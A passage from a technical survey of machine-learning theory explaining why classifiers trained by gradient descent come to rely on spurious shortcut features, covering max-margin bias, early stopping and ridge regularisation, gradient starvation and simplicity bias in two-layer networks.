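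If the norm does grow with sample size, the theorem explains why the max-margin classifier got steadily worse in the digit experiment as the shortcut's agreement with the label rose. Higher agreement leaves fewer minority examples, which lowers r and makes the shortcut more useful. The four-point data set shows no gradual effect because all its animals are equally easy to recognise, so one minority example imposes the same condition as a thousand.

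This kind of reliance doesn't necessarily cause many errors. With weights of (0.4, 0.3), if the shortcut is reversed on every example, the classifier misclassifies only the one animal in ten whose core value has size 1. The other nine still have a margin of 1, so accuracy is 90%. Puli and colleagues make a similar objection to the theorem, with an example where the shortcut has positive weight but test accuracy is 100%. They set out to find conditions under which the max-margin classifier does worse than chance on the minority group.

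### Fitting the minority group with noise

In the model that Puli and colleagues study, every core value is equally easy to read. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = (B·z, y, δ).

This is the general form of the 300-coordinate example. The shortcut z equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, B is greater than 1, and δ is d − 2 coordinates of independent standard Gaussian noise.

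The noise is useless for predicting new examples, but it can help a classifier fit the training set. Suppose the training set has n examples, of which k belong to the minority group. Let the noise weights be γ times the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

Each noise vector has a squared length of about d, so these weights raise the margin of every minority example by about γd. They change each majority margin by a random amount of typical size γ√(kd), which is much smaller when d is much larger than k. Raising every minority margin by 1 requires γ = 1/d, and the length of the noise weights is then about

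γ√(kd) = √(k/d).

With 10 minority examples and 100,000 coordinates, for instance, this is only 0.01. High-dimensional noise makes it easy to memorise a few examples, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example hardly affects the others.

A classifier can therefore ignore the core. A weight of about 1/B on the shortcut gives the majority group a margin of 1 and the minority group a margin of −1. The weights on the noise must then raise each minority margin by 2, which requires a noise component of length about 2√(k/d). The squared length of the whole weight vector is about 4k/d + 1/B², compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the core.

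It is not enough to beat the core alone, since a classifier that relies mainly on the core can also use noise. Puli and colleagues therefore bound the weights of every classifier with w_core ≥ B·w_short. Their proof uses duality, but the same bound comes from averaging the margins of the k minority examples and 9k majority examples. In that average, the core contributes w_core and the shortcut contributes 0.8·B·w_short, so together they supply less than 2·w_core. The average of 10k noise vectors has a length of only about √(d/10k), which limits how much the noise can add. For the average margin to reach 1, the squared length of the weights must be at least about

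1 / (4 + d/(10k)).

Suppose d = 1,000k and B = 50. Any classifier that relies more on the core than on the shortcut needs weights of length at least about 0.098. A classifier that uses the shortcut and noise needs only about 0.066, so it has a larger margin.

Theorem 1 turns this comparison into a guarantee. It states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if

- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10,
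- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), and
- B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has B·w_short > w_core. The condition on k leaves enough majority examples for the averaging argument. The condition on d keeps the random changes to the majority margins small on all n examples at once, and the condition on B makes the shortcut cheap to use.

For a new minority example, the noise weights contribute a random amount centred on zero. The average margin is therefore w_core − B·w_short, which is negative, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The classifier still labels the training minority examples correctly because it has memorised their noise.

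Corollary 1 extends the result to models with fewer parameters than training examples. If d = τn for some τ below 1, the conclusion holds as long as

k < n · min(1/10, τ/(C₁·log(3n))).

The constants make both results hard to apply. In the proof, C₂ is about 0.7, but C₁ is more than five million. With 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority group, Theorem 1 requires more than four billion coordinates. Corollary 1 allows even one minority example only if the training set has more than 100 million examples.

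The corollary also limits how common minority examples can be. If p stays fixed below 1, the minority group grows in proportion to n, but the corollary allows it to grow only as n/log n. Even with smaller constants, the conditions therefore eventually fail unless the shortcut agrees with the label more and more often as the data set grows.

### What the linear simulation shows

The earlier simulation, in which a model with almost no training loss did worse than chance on reversed data, used this data model with n = 1,000, d = 300, B = 10 and p = 0.9. Test accuracy was about 90% on the majority group and 30% on the minority group. The minority group made up nine-tenths of the test set, so overall accuracy would have been about 36%.

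Puli and colleagues present this simulation as an example of max-margin bias without overparameterisation, because the model has fewer weights than training examples. But the simulation is far outside their theorem's conditions, and the argument behind the theorem does not explain it either. With about 100 minority examples and 300 coordinates, fitting the minority group by the construction in the proof needs noise weights of length 2√(100/300), about 1.15, while using the core alone needs a length of only 1.

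An approximate calculation suggests that the true max-margin classifier would not fail here. Let sᵢ be the part of the required margin that the core and shortcut leave unmet on example i: 1 − w_core − B·w_short for the majority group and 1 − w_core + B·w_short for the minority group. By Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for problems with Gaussian data, noise weights of length q can make up the difference only if, approximately,

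(d − 2)·q² ≥ Σ E[max(0, sᵢ + q·g)²],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and the sum runs over the training examples. The smallest weights that satisfy this condition have w_core of about 0.99, B·w_short of about 0.1 and q of about 0.1. A classifier with these weights would label almost every test example correctly, even with the shortcut reversed.

The 298 noise coordinates are barely enough to separate 1,000 examples without the core feature. Noise weights large enough to memorise the minority group also disturb the margins of hundreds of majority examples, so using the core feature takes a much smaller weight norm.

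If this estimate is right, the trained model failed either because it was still far from the max-margin solution or because its optimiser was moving toward a different one. The first explanation is plausible because convergence is so slow that the weights can still be far from their limit after 50,000 passes. A tiny training loss does not rule this out, since every separating direction can bring the loss close to zero. The simulation is good evidence that training can favour a shortcut over a perfect core feature, but it does not show that the max-margin solution does so at these settings.

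### The dispute over overparameterisation

A model is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. The best-known account of how this affects shortcuts comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They varied model size under a loss reweighted to give each combination of label and shortcut value equal total weight.

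On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to reach zero training error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on randomly transformed image features. Its worst-group error was lowest with 90 features, at 26.6%, and was at least 42.4% for every version that fitted the training set perfectly. Average test error fell as model size increased on both data sets.

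These results apply to reweighted training. Under ordinary ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size. A small reweighted model cannot fit every training example, so it must learn a rule that also works for the minority group, whereas a large one can memorise the minority examples and use the shortcut for the rest. Reweighting has no effect at the max-margin limit because that solution does not depend on the example weights.

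Sagawa and colleagues explain the choice between the core feature and the shortcut by the number of examples a classifier must memorise when it uses each one. Their linear model has a core coordinate x_core ~ N(y, σ_core²), a shortcut coordinate with much less noise, and N noise coordinates whose combined squared length stays near a constant σ_noise². A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority group, so its squared norm grows with the number of minority examples. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise every example whose core value is misleading or too weak, which is a constant fraction of the training set. When the minority group is small enough, using the shortcut requires memorising fewer examples.

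They prove that the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least 2/3 when N is large enough, under conditions that include σ_core² ≥ 1 and at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. Without the noise coordinates, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 in a comparable large-sample case.

This argument depends on the core feature being noisy. At σ_core = 1, the core value has the wrong sign on 16% of examples. The shortcut is so reliable in training that even the best possible predictor would follow it unless the core value had the opposite sign and a magnitude above about 3.8. If the core were noiseless, a core-only classifier would have a norm of 1 and would not need to memorise any examples. With 2,000 majority examples for each minority example and the largest σ_noise² that the theorem allows, memorising the minority group would require noise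 weights with a norm of about 27, so the max-margin classifier would use the core.

Puli and colleagues reach a different result with a noiseless core because their noise vectors get longer as the number of coordinates, d, grows. Each coordinate has a variance of 1, so the squared length is about d, and memorising requires a smaller weight norm as d rises. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem keeps the squared length near σ_noise² however many coordinates there are. The outcome therefore depends on the length of the noise vectors relative to the core, the size of the shortcut and the number of minority examples to fit, not on the number of parameters alone.

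A max-margin classifier can use a shortcut even when the core is noiseless and the model has no more parameters than training examples. The B = 2 example has only two weights, and its solution is the same with four training examples or four million, provided that no minority example has a core value close to ±1. Corollary 1 shows the same for identical core values and random noise, but only for enormous data sets with very few minority examples.

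These results don't settle how model size affects ordinary ERM in practice. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also points out that the earlier overparameterisation result was for reweighted training, and it analyses ERM directly for regression. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss. Some reliance can improve performance on data like the training set, but not when the core feature is fully predictive.

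### Why a model without noise coordinates gives the opposite verdict

According to Puli and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues conclude that ERM learns only the core feature in linear tasks of this kind. Puli and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the lack of extra noise dimensions in the inputs. Without δ, the model reduces to the four-point data set, where one minority example is enough to remove the shortcut's weight.

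With noise coordinates, the classifier can also reach a margin of 1 on that example by memorising its noise, without learning anything that applies to other animals on the same ground. The minority examples are still evidence that the shortcut is unreliable, but the classifier can fit each one separately in this way.

The theorem by Ahuja and colleagues also concerns error over the whole distribution, which memorising noise cannot reduce because new examples have new noise. Memorising also stops being worthwhile in a large enough sample if d is fixed and p is below 1. The minority group keeps growing as examples are added, and fitting it with noise eventually takes larger weights than using the core feature.

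## Theory of training stopped early or regularised

On the four-point data set, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, but gradient descent reaches that classifier only in the limit. Real training stops after a finite time, and it often includes a penalty on large weights. Either the finite training time or the penalty is enough to leave some weight on the shortcut.

### Gradient descent on the four points

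Take B = 1, the exponential loss and weights that start at zero. The average loss is

L = p·e^−(w_core + w_short) + (1 − p)·e^−(w_core − w_short),

where w_core + w_short is the margin on the majority group and w_core − w_short is the margin on the minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case for very small steps, with t standing for the number of steps times the step size. The weights then change at the rates

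dw_core/dt = p·e^−(w_core + w_short) + (1 − p)·e^−(w_core − w_short)

dw_short/dt = p·e^−(w_core + w_short) − (1 − p)·e^−(w_core − w_short).

Adding the two equations leaves only the majority margin, and subtracting them leaves only the minority margin:

d(w_core + w_short)/dt = 2p·e^−(w_core + w_short)

d(w_core − w_short)/dt = 2(1 − p)·e^−(w_core − w_short).

Each can now be solved by itself:

w_core + w_short = ln(1 + 2pt)

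w_core − w_short = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Half the sum of these is the core weight, and half the difference is the shortcut weight. For p = 0.9 they give:

| t | w_core | w_short | w_short / w_core | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.0097 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.000001 |

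With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps.

### Why the shortcut weight persists

At the start every example has the same loss, so all examples count equally in the gradient. The first step therefore moves the core weight in proportion to 1 and the shortcut weight in proportion to the majority group's share minus the minority group's share, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 here. Early steps push the model towards the shortcut because the majority group is larger, which is the effect of statistical skew.

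The majority margin then grows faster than the minority margin, and each majority example counts for less. The two groups' pushes on the shortcut weight come closer to cancelling as it approaches

½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

or 1.10 for p = 0.9. This is also the weight that would minimise the exponential loss if the shortcut were the only feature, so having a perfect core feature doesn't lower it at all.

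Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to later gradients being too small to remove the absorbed correlation quickly. The gradients do become tiny, but the closed form shows that they never reduce the shortcut weight here. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing. The core weight grows at a rate equal to the loss, which falls roughly as 1/t, so the weight grows only as ln t. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would take t of about 10⁴⁸.

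The logistic loss behaves almost identically. The shortcut weight peaks at about 1.14 near t = 55 and then drifts towards 1.10, so later gradients remove a little of it. The ratios at t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 are still 0.17 and 0.08.

Larger steps can make up for the shrinking gradients. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the rate of convergence to the maximum margin from 1/log t to log t/√t for the exponential loss. On the four points, dividing the gradient by the current loss makes the core weight grow at a constant rate, and the ratio then reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 110.

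A learned shortcut can also slow the learning of the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) considers a network with one part for the shortcut and a separate part for the core feature, trained with cross-entropy loss. Once the shortcut part has reached its best output, the gradient on the core part is 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

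### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to any easy-to-learn task without geometric skew. The full statement requires the core features to have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. For the exponential loss, very small steps and a start at zero, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's,

B·w_short / |w_core · x_core|,

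lies, up to constant factors, between

ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = ½ and increase with p. In the full version, the lower bound also depends on B and on the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example.

The upper bound comes from the equation for the shortcut weight. When the core features have the same distribution in both groups, that equation becomes

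dw_short/dt = K(t) · B · (p·e^−(B·w_short) − (1 − p)·e^(B·w_short)),

where K(t) is a positive number that depends only on the core features. These features affect how fast the shortcut weight grows but not where it stops, so B·w_short can never exceed ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The core's contribution grows as ln t because the weights approach the max-margin direction at that rate, and dividing one by the other gives the bound.

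The appendix also gives explicit bounds for the four points. For the exponential loss with p = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the bounds on the ratio are 0.11 and 0.29, and the exact value is 0.17. The corresponding upper bound for the logistic loss is misprinted with (1 − p)/p in place of p/(1 − p), which would make the bound negative.

Unlike geometric skew, statistical skew does not depend on which minority examples are in the sample. Collecting ten times as much data at the same p leaves the four-point dynamics unchanged. An ordinary sample of photographs does not meet the theorem's condition on the core features, so Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in neural networks by duplicating the majority examples, which changes the proportions without adding new images.

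### How much this matters for errors

The classifier in this example labels all four training points correctly. The minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive as soon as training begins, so reversing the shortcut on every example would cause no errors either. To cause an error, the shortcut would have to point the wrong way and be about six times its training size at t = 1,000, or about twelve times its training size at t = 1,000,000.

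A larger shortcut causes errors early in training. With B = 10 and p = 0.9, the first steps make the minority margin negative, because the shortcut's contribution grows 80 times as fast as the core's. But the shortcut's contribution cannot exceed 1.10, and the core's contribution overtakes it when t is a little above 3.

Statistical skew alone therefore cannot explain why the model in the 300-coordinate simulation by Puli and colleagues, which had the same B and p, failed on new minority examples. On the four points, gradient descent reaches a training loss as low as the simulation's only when the core contributes about 20 to each margin and the shortcut about 1.1. In the simulation, the noise coordinates must have supplied much of the margin on the minority training examples, so the loss could fall while the core weight was still small.

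### Early stopping and weight penalties

Stopping early keeps the weights small, and so does regularisation, which here means adding a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the two. They consider any smooth convex loss and a start at zero, and match gradient descent stopped at time t with the minimiser of

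L(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖², with λ = 1/t.

They prove that the two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and that their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

The match is much closer on the four points. With the logistic loss and p = 0.9, the penalised solution for λ = 0.001 has a shortcut-to-core ratio of 0.19, compared with 0.17 for gradient descent at t = 1,000. The two directions are about one degree apart.

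*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) had already shown that gradient descent and the regularization path converge to the same direction if either converges in direction, but it left open what happens when training stops much earlier. The 45-degree bound covers every stopping time, but it is too loose to determine how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, weights of (1, 0), which ignore the second feature, are exactly 45 degrees from weights of (1, 1), which use both features equally.

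Wu and colleagues show that early stopping also helps when labels are noisy. In a class of high-dimensional problems, it needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. Their result does not apply to a fully predictive core feature, because they assume a constant amount of label noise.

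### Ridge regression on the four points

Ridge regression makes the effect of a penalty easier to calculate. It fits the labels by least squares and minimises

average of (w_core·x_core + w_short·x_short − y)² + λ(w_core² + w_short²).

Let c = 2p − 1, the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ)·w_core + cB·w_short = 1

cB·w_core + (B² + λ)·w_short = cB,

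and solving these gives

w_short = cBλ / ((1 + λ)(B² + λ) − c²B²).

At λ = 0 the shortcut weight is zero for any p below 1. With B = 1, p = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.81 on the core and 0.14 on the shortcut. The shortcut weight is largest at λ = 0.6, where it is 0.25 and the core weight is 0.5. Beyond that point both weights shrink, but the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.8.

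This happens because ridge shrinks weights most in directions with little variance, and the evidence against the shortcut lies in such a direction. The sum of the two features, divided by √2, has a variance of 1.8. Their difference, divided by √2, has a variance of only 0.2, because it is zero on every majority example. Without a penalty, least squares gives the sum and the difference equal weights, and the shortcut cancels out. At λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the weight on the sum by 1.8/1.9, or 0.95, and the weight on the difference by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, so the shortcut no longer cancels out.

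With B = 1, the classifier still labels all four points correctly at any λ. With B = 10, the shortcut needs only a small weight, and any λ above about 0.46 makes the classifier mislabel every minority example, including those in the training set.

The same shrinkage can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear probes, which are linear models that read a variable from a network's internal activations. Unregularised probes put large weights on directions that hardly vary, because even a small covariance with the target is enough to produce them. When the researchers used such a probe to edit a small transformer's activations, the mean squared error between the output and what the edit should have produced was 0.214. With a ridge probe at λ = 0.1, the error was 0.002. Ridge helps here because the misleading directions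 have low variance, whereas on the four points the low-variance direction is the one that exposes the shortcut.

The effect of stopping early fades much sooner under squared loss than under exponential or logistic loss. Squared loss has its minimum at finite weights, and the weights approach it exponentially fast, so gradient descent on half the average squared error brings the shortcut-to-core ratio below 0.0001 by t = 50.

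### High-dimensional regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli extend the ridge analysis to core and shortcut features with d coordinates each. The label is a linear function of the core feature plus random noise, so the core feature is fully informative but not fully predictive. They measure reliance on the shortcut by replacing an input's core feature with an unrelated one and taking the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For cows and camels, this would mean replacing the animal in each image with a random one and checking whether the output still follows the original label.

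Their first result is that when λ = 0 and there are enough examples for a unique least-squares solution, reliance on the shortcut is zero on average over the label noise, however strongly the shortcut correlates with the core. This is because the least-squares weights equal the true weights plus an error caused by the noise, and that error does not favour either sign of the shortcut.

For λ > 0, with a sample size proportional to d, they prove that reliance is close to

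θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ.

Here θ is the vector of true weights, which are zero on the shortcut. Σ is the covariance matrix of the input, P keeps only the shortcut coordinates, and τ is the effective amount of regularisation. With unlimited data, τ equals λ, and for the two features above the expression reduces to cB·w_short, with w_short from the ridge formula. With n examples and 2d < n, τ can be as large as λ/(1 − 2d/n), so few examples per coordinate can act like a stronger penalty.

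Bombari and Mondelli use this expression to bound reliance in terms of the data:

- The bound rises as the core feature determines more of the shortcut. In the two-feature case with B = 1, the variance left in the shortcut once the core is known is 1 − c², or 0.36 at p = 0.9.
- It also rises with the largest variance of the shortcut in any single direction. They treat this as a measure of simplicity, since a uniform background varies in only a few ways.

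They tested the second point on photographs of boats and trucks by spreading the background's variance more evenly across directions. Reliance on the background fell as its variance became more even.

Choosing λ by test loss does not remove reliance on the shortcut. With enough examples per coordinate, and core coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reliance is positive and still increasing with λ at the value that minimises test loss. This result depends on label noise, because without it unregularised least squares recovers the true weights exactly from at least 2d independent examples, so the best λ is zero and there is no reliance.

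### Regularisation from a wide model

A model can also behave as if it were regularised when its loss has no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-features models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and train only the output weights. If the number of random features N grows sufficiently faster than n, the model's predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original input with

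λ_effective = (2d/n)·(μ_rest²/μ₁²) + (2d/N)·(λ/μ₁²),

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the layer's activation function and μ_rest its nonlinear part.

The first term remains when λ = 0. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, it is about 0.05 for the common tanh activation and about 0.005 for a nearly linear one. In the paper's experiments, the unpenalised tanh model clearly relied on the shortcut, while the nearly linear model hardly relied on it.

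The nonlinear part has this effect because it gives each training example a component that hardly overlaps with those of other examples, as the noise coordinates do in the model of Puli and colleagues. These components can fit whatever the linear part leaves unexplained, so the linear part does not have to fit the labels exactly. Making the layer wider does not strengthen the effect, because N does not appear in the first term.

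Bombari and Mondelli also trained wide two-layer networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks. These networks relied on the shortcut even with almost no penalty, as the theorem would suggest. But the theorem holds only when the first layer is fixed, and training changes that layer in these networks.

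## Theory of neural networks offered a simpler shortcut

In the linear tasks, the classifier could use the core feature directly from its input. In other tasks, a core feature can be fully predictive but require a more complex function than the shortcut. For example, detecting an animal's shape may require a more complex function than detecting the colour of the ground.

The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR). Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Together they determine the label, but each alone is uncorrelated with it. No linear rule on the pair gets more than three of the four combinations right, whereas a linear rule needs only one weight to use a shortcut that agrees with the label on 90% of examples.

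### Gradient starvation

As with the exponential loss, an example with a large margin adds little to the gradient of the logistic loss. Its contribution is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), so once an easy feature raises the margin m from 0 to 5, the example contributes only about 1/75 as much to learning other features. Des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They found that common features within a class slow the learning of rare ones.

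Minority examples limit the effect. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut, which agrees with the label with probability p, and has reached the shortcut weight that minimises the logistic loss. Majority examples then have a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)) and a gradient factor of 1 − p. Minority examples have the opposite margin and a factor of p. The average over the training set is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

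compared with ½ at the start of training. The gradient on the core feature is therefore 4p(1 − p) times its initial size, the same slowdown that *Complexity Matters* derives. Starvation is complete only at p = 1, when there is no minority group and the shortcut's margin can grow without limit.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) give an example of the p = 1 case in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise) to separate two interleaved crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the crescents by a small gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay,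 dropout, batch normalisation and switching to the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

### What the starvation theorem proves

To analyse the effect, Pezeshki and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation. In a sufficiently wide network, the weights hardly move from their starting values, so the output is nearly linear in the change of weights θ:

ŷ = Φ₀θ.

Row i of Φ₀ is the gradient of the output on example i at the start of training. Multiplying each row by its label and taking the singular value decomposition gives

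YΦ₀ = U S Vᵀ.

The paper calls the rows of Vᵀ "features". The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and the entry U_ij is that feature's weight in example i. The margins on the training examples are Uz, where z_j is the network's response to feature j.

The loss is the logistic loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the response to feature 2 at the optimum, that is, if

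dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

This definition compares the end points of training, although the informal account describes what happens during training. The proof also uses a dual problem, with one variable per example. Solving it gives the same solution as gradient descent but follows a different path, so the theorem does not describe the order in which a network learns features.

Theorem 2 covers two features and two examples, with

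| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

as the matrix U. At δ = 0, each feature occurs in only one example and neither affects the other. Lemma 1 approximates the solution for small δ, and Theorem 2 uses it to show that feature 1 starves feature 2 whenever δ > 0 and s₁ > s₂. In the paper's numerical illustration, U has entries of 0.8 and 0.6 in place of √(1 − δ²) and δ, s₂ stays at 2, and s₁ rises from 2 to 6. With a penalty of λ = 1, the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.16, while the response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62.

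In this matrix, feature 1 has positive weight in both examples, so it always points to the right label, whereas feature 2 points to the wrong label on example 1. The theorem therefore shows that a strong, fully predictive feature starves a weaker, imperfect one. It does not show that a strong, imperfect shortcut starves a weaker, perfect core feature, because in that case δ changes sign and the derivative in the proof becomes positive. If the two features swap roles in the numerical illustration, raising the strength of the imperfect feature from 2 to 6 leaves the response to the perfect one at about 1.46.

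The paper's features also need not match the core and the shortcut. On the four-point data set with B = 1, for example, they are the sum and the difference of these two. The sum is zero on every minority example and the difference is zero on every majority example, so neither can starve the other. A classifier trained on this data set with a penalty still gives the shortcut some weight, as the ridge calculation showed for squared loss.

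### The objection from nearly orthogonal examples

Puli and colleagues object that Lemma 1 does not apply to their linear task. If U is close to the identity matrix, each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, so any two examples must be nearly orthogonal. In their task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of

B² + 1 + noise,

which is 101 plus noise at B = 10. About half of these pairs exceed 101.

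An inner product of 101 is about a quarter of an example's squared length, which averages 399 with 300 coordinates. The shortcut's effect accumulates because all the examples share its direction. With 1,000 examples, the strongest feature is almost exactly the shortcut, and its weight has nearly the same size, about 0.03, in every example. Lemma 1 requires one weight close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the objection is correct. It probably applies to photographs too, since many share similar backgrounds.

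It does not refute the informal account, because a large margin reduces an example's gradient whether or not examples are orthogonal. Pezeshki and colleagues say that the reasoning behind Theorem 2 extends naturally to more dimensions, but do not prove this. For ordinary networks, they rely on experiments, including tests of spectral decoupling, a penalty on the size of the network's outputs.

### Networks that ignore every feature but the linear one

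The NTK approximation describes the lazy regime, in which a network's hidden units stay close to their random starting values. In the rich regime, which depends on a different scale of starting values, training changes the hidden units substantially. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove results for both regimes in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

They define simplicity bias by how little of the input a model uses. A model has low-dimensional simplicity bias if a small number of directions in the input space meet two conditions:

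- The model's output on an example hardly changes if the part of the input outside these directions comes from another example.
- A separate model trained only on that outside part still reaches high accuracy.

The second condition excludes cases in which the model ignores the rest of the input because it contains nothing useful.

Their main theorem assumes that the coordinates of the input are independent once the label is known. One coordinate, x₁, separates the classes linearly. It is at least γ for one class, say cows, and at most −γ for the other, camels. No other coordinate separates the classes linearly, because each can be −1 or +1 for cows and 0 for camels. But at least one of these other coordinates also determines the label, for example through its absolute value.

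Suppose an infinitely wide network trains in the rich regime by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If γ ≥ 1, training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up computing

f(x) = [ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

Only x₁ appears in this formula, however many other coordinates could have classified the data.

The proof uses an earlier result that such a network converges to a max-margin classifier, where the margin is now maximized over networks instead of linear functions. An example with one nonlinear coordinate, x₂, shows why that classifier ignores nonlinear coordinates. All cows have x₁ = γ, half have x₂ = +1 and half have x₂ = −1, and a neuron's input weights and bias together have length 1. If the neuron is active on both halves, any weight on x₂ raises its output on one half and lowers it equally on the other,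 so its average output is highest, at √(γ² + 1), with no weight on x₂. If it is active on only one half, its average is at most ½√(γ² + 2). At γ = 1, these values are 1.41 and 0.87, so the neuron's limited length is better used on x₁ and the bias. The condition γ ≥ 1 ensures that a neuron suited to one class outputs zero on the other.

This preference is stronger than that of the linear max-margin classifier, which gives the animal and the ground equal weight on the four-point data set with p = 1 and B = 1. Here the more complex feature gets no weight.

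However, the theorem assumes training data with no minority group. The linear feature is right on every training example, so nothing in the data shows that it might be unreliable. A single cow with x₁ = −γ would violate the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem doesn't show how much the network would then rely on the other coordinates.

The result for the lazy regime covers one specific data set. The linear coordinate is always γ times the label, and each of the other d − 1 coordinates is ±1 for one class and 0 for the other. If d is large enough and γ lies between 7 and a small multiple of √d, the predicted label depends only on the linear coordinate, though the output may still vary with the other coordinates.

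Morwani and colleagues also tested their definition on images. They passed each image through a pretrained network with fixed weights and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on the resulting 2,048 features. On Waterbirds in the rich regime, the small network reached 91.9% accuracy. When they kept only three directions of each image's features and took the rest from another image, accuracy on the first image's label was still 91.5%, although the outputs changed by about 25% on average. On a two-class set of everyday photographs, keeping a single direction gave 89.9% accuracy, down from 93.1%.

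These tests show that the small networks use few directions, but they don't show that those directions represent a shortcut. A single direction in a pretrained network's features could encode the bird, the background or a mixture of the two.

### XOR with a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task that does have a minority group. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two,

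y = −x₁x₂,

without any label noise. The third coordinate, x₃, is the shortcut. It agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is now the share of minority examples and not a penalty. The other d − 3 coordinates are random.

The model is a two-layer ReLU network whose output is the average of a·ReLU(w·x) over its neurons. Training updates both layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss. Every step uses a batch of new examples rather than drawing from a fixed training set, which rules out the memorisation of minority examples that Puli and colleagues found in linear models.

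A network of this kind can represent the core feature with only four neurons, which together compute

(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) / 2.

This equals the label on every input. Any failure must therefore come from what training finds, not from what the network can express.

At the start, the network's output is close to zero and every example counts equally. For a neuron with output weight a, the push on the shortcut weight w₃ is about

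a(½ − λ),

because the neuron is active on about half the examples and the shortcut usually agrees with the label. This push doesn't require the neuron to use the shortcut already. The push on its core weights, those on x₁ and x₂, does have such a requirement. XOR makes the relevant average zero unless the neuron is active more often for some combinations of x₁ and x₂ than for others, and this happens only if it already has some weight on them. If the initial weight vector has length θ, its core part is only about θ/√d. The shortcut therefore starts with an advantage of about √d.

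The proof follows training through three phases. In this table, η is the learning rate, C is a large constant and the lengths leave out constant factors:

| Phase | Number of steps | Shortcut weight | Core weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Takes the same sign as a in every neuron | Stay near their starting size |
| Ib | log log d / η | Grows geometrically to about θ(log d)^C | Reach at most about θ(log d)^2C / √d |
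| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly | Grow by at most a power of log d |

Phase Ia is very short because the shortcut weights that start with the wrong sign are small and quickly cross zero. Once the signs match, a larger shortcut weight leads to a larger output weight and vice versa, which produces the geometric growth of phase Ib. The core weights also grow geometrically in this phase, and nothing suppresses them yet, but they started too far behind. By the end of phase Ib, the network labels almost every input by the sign of x₃.

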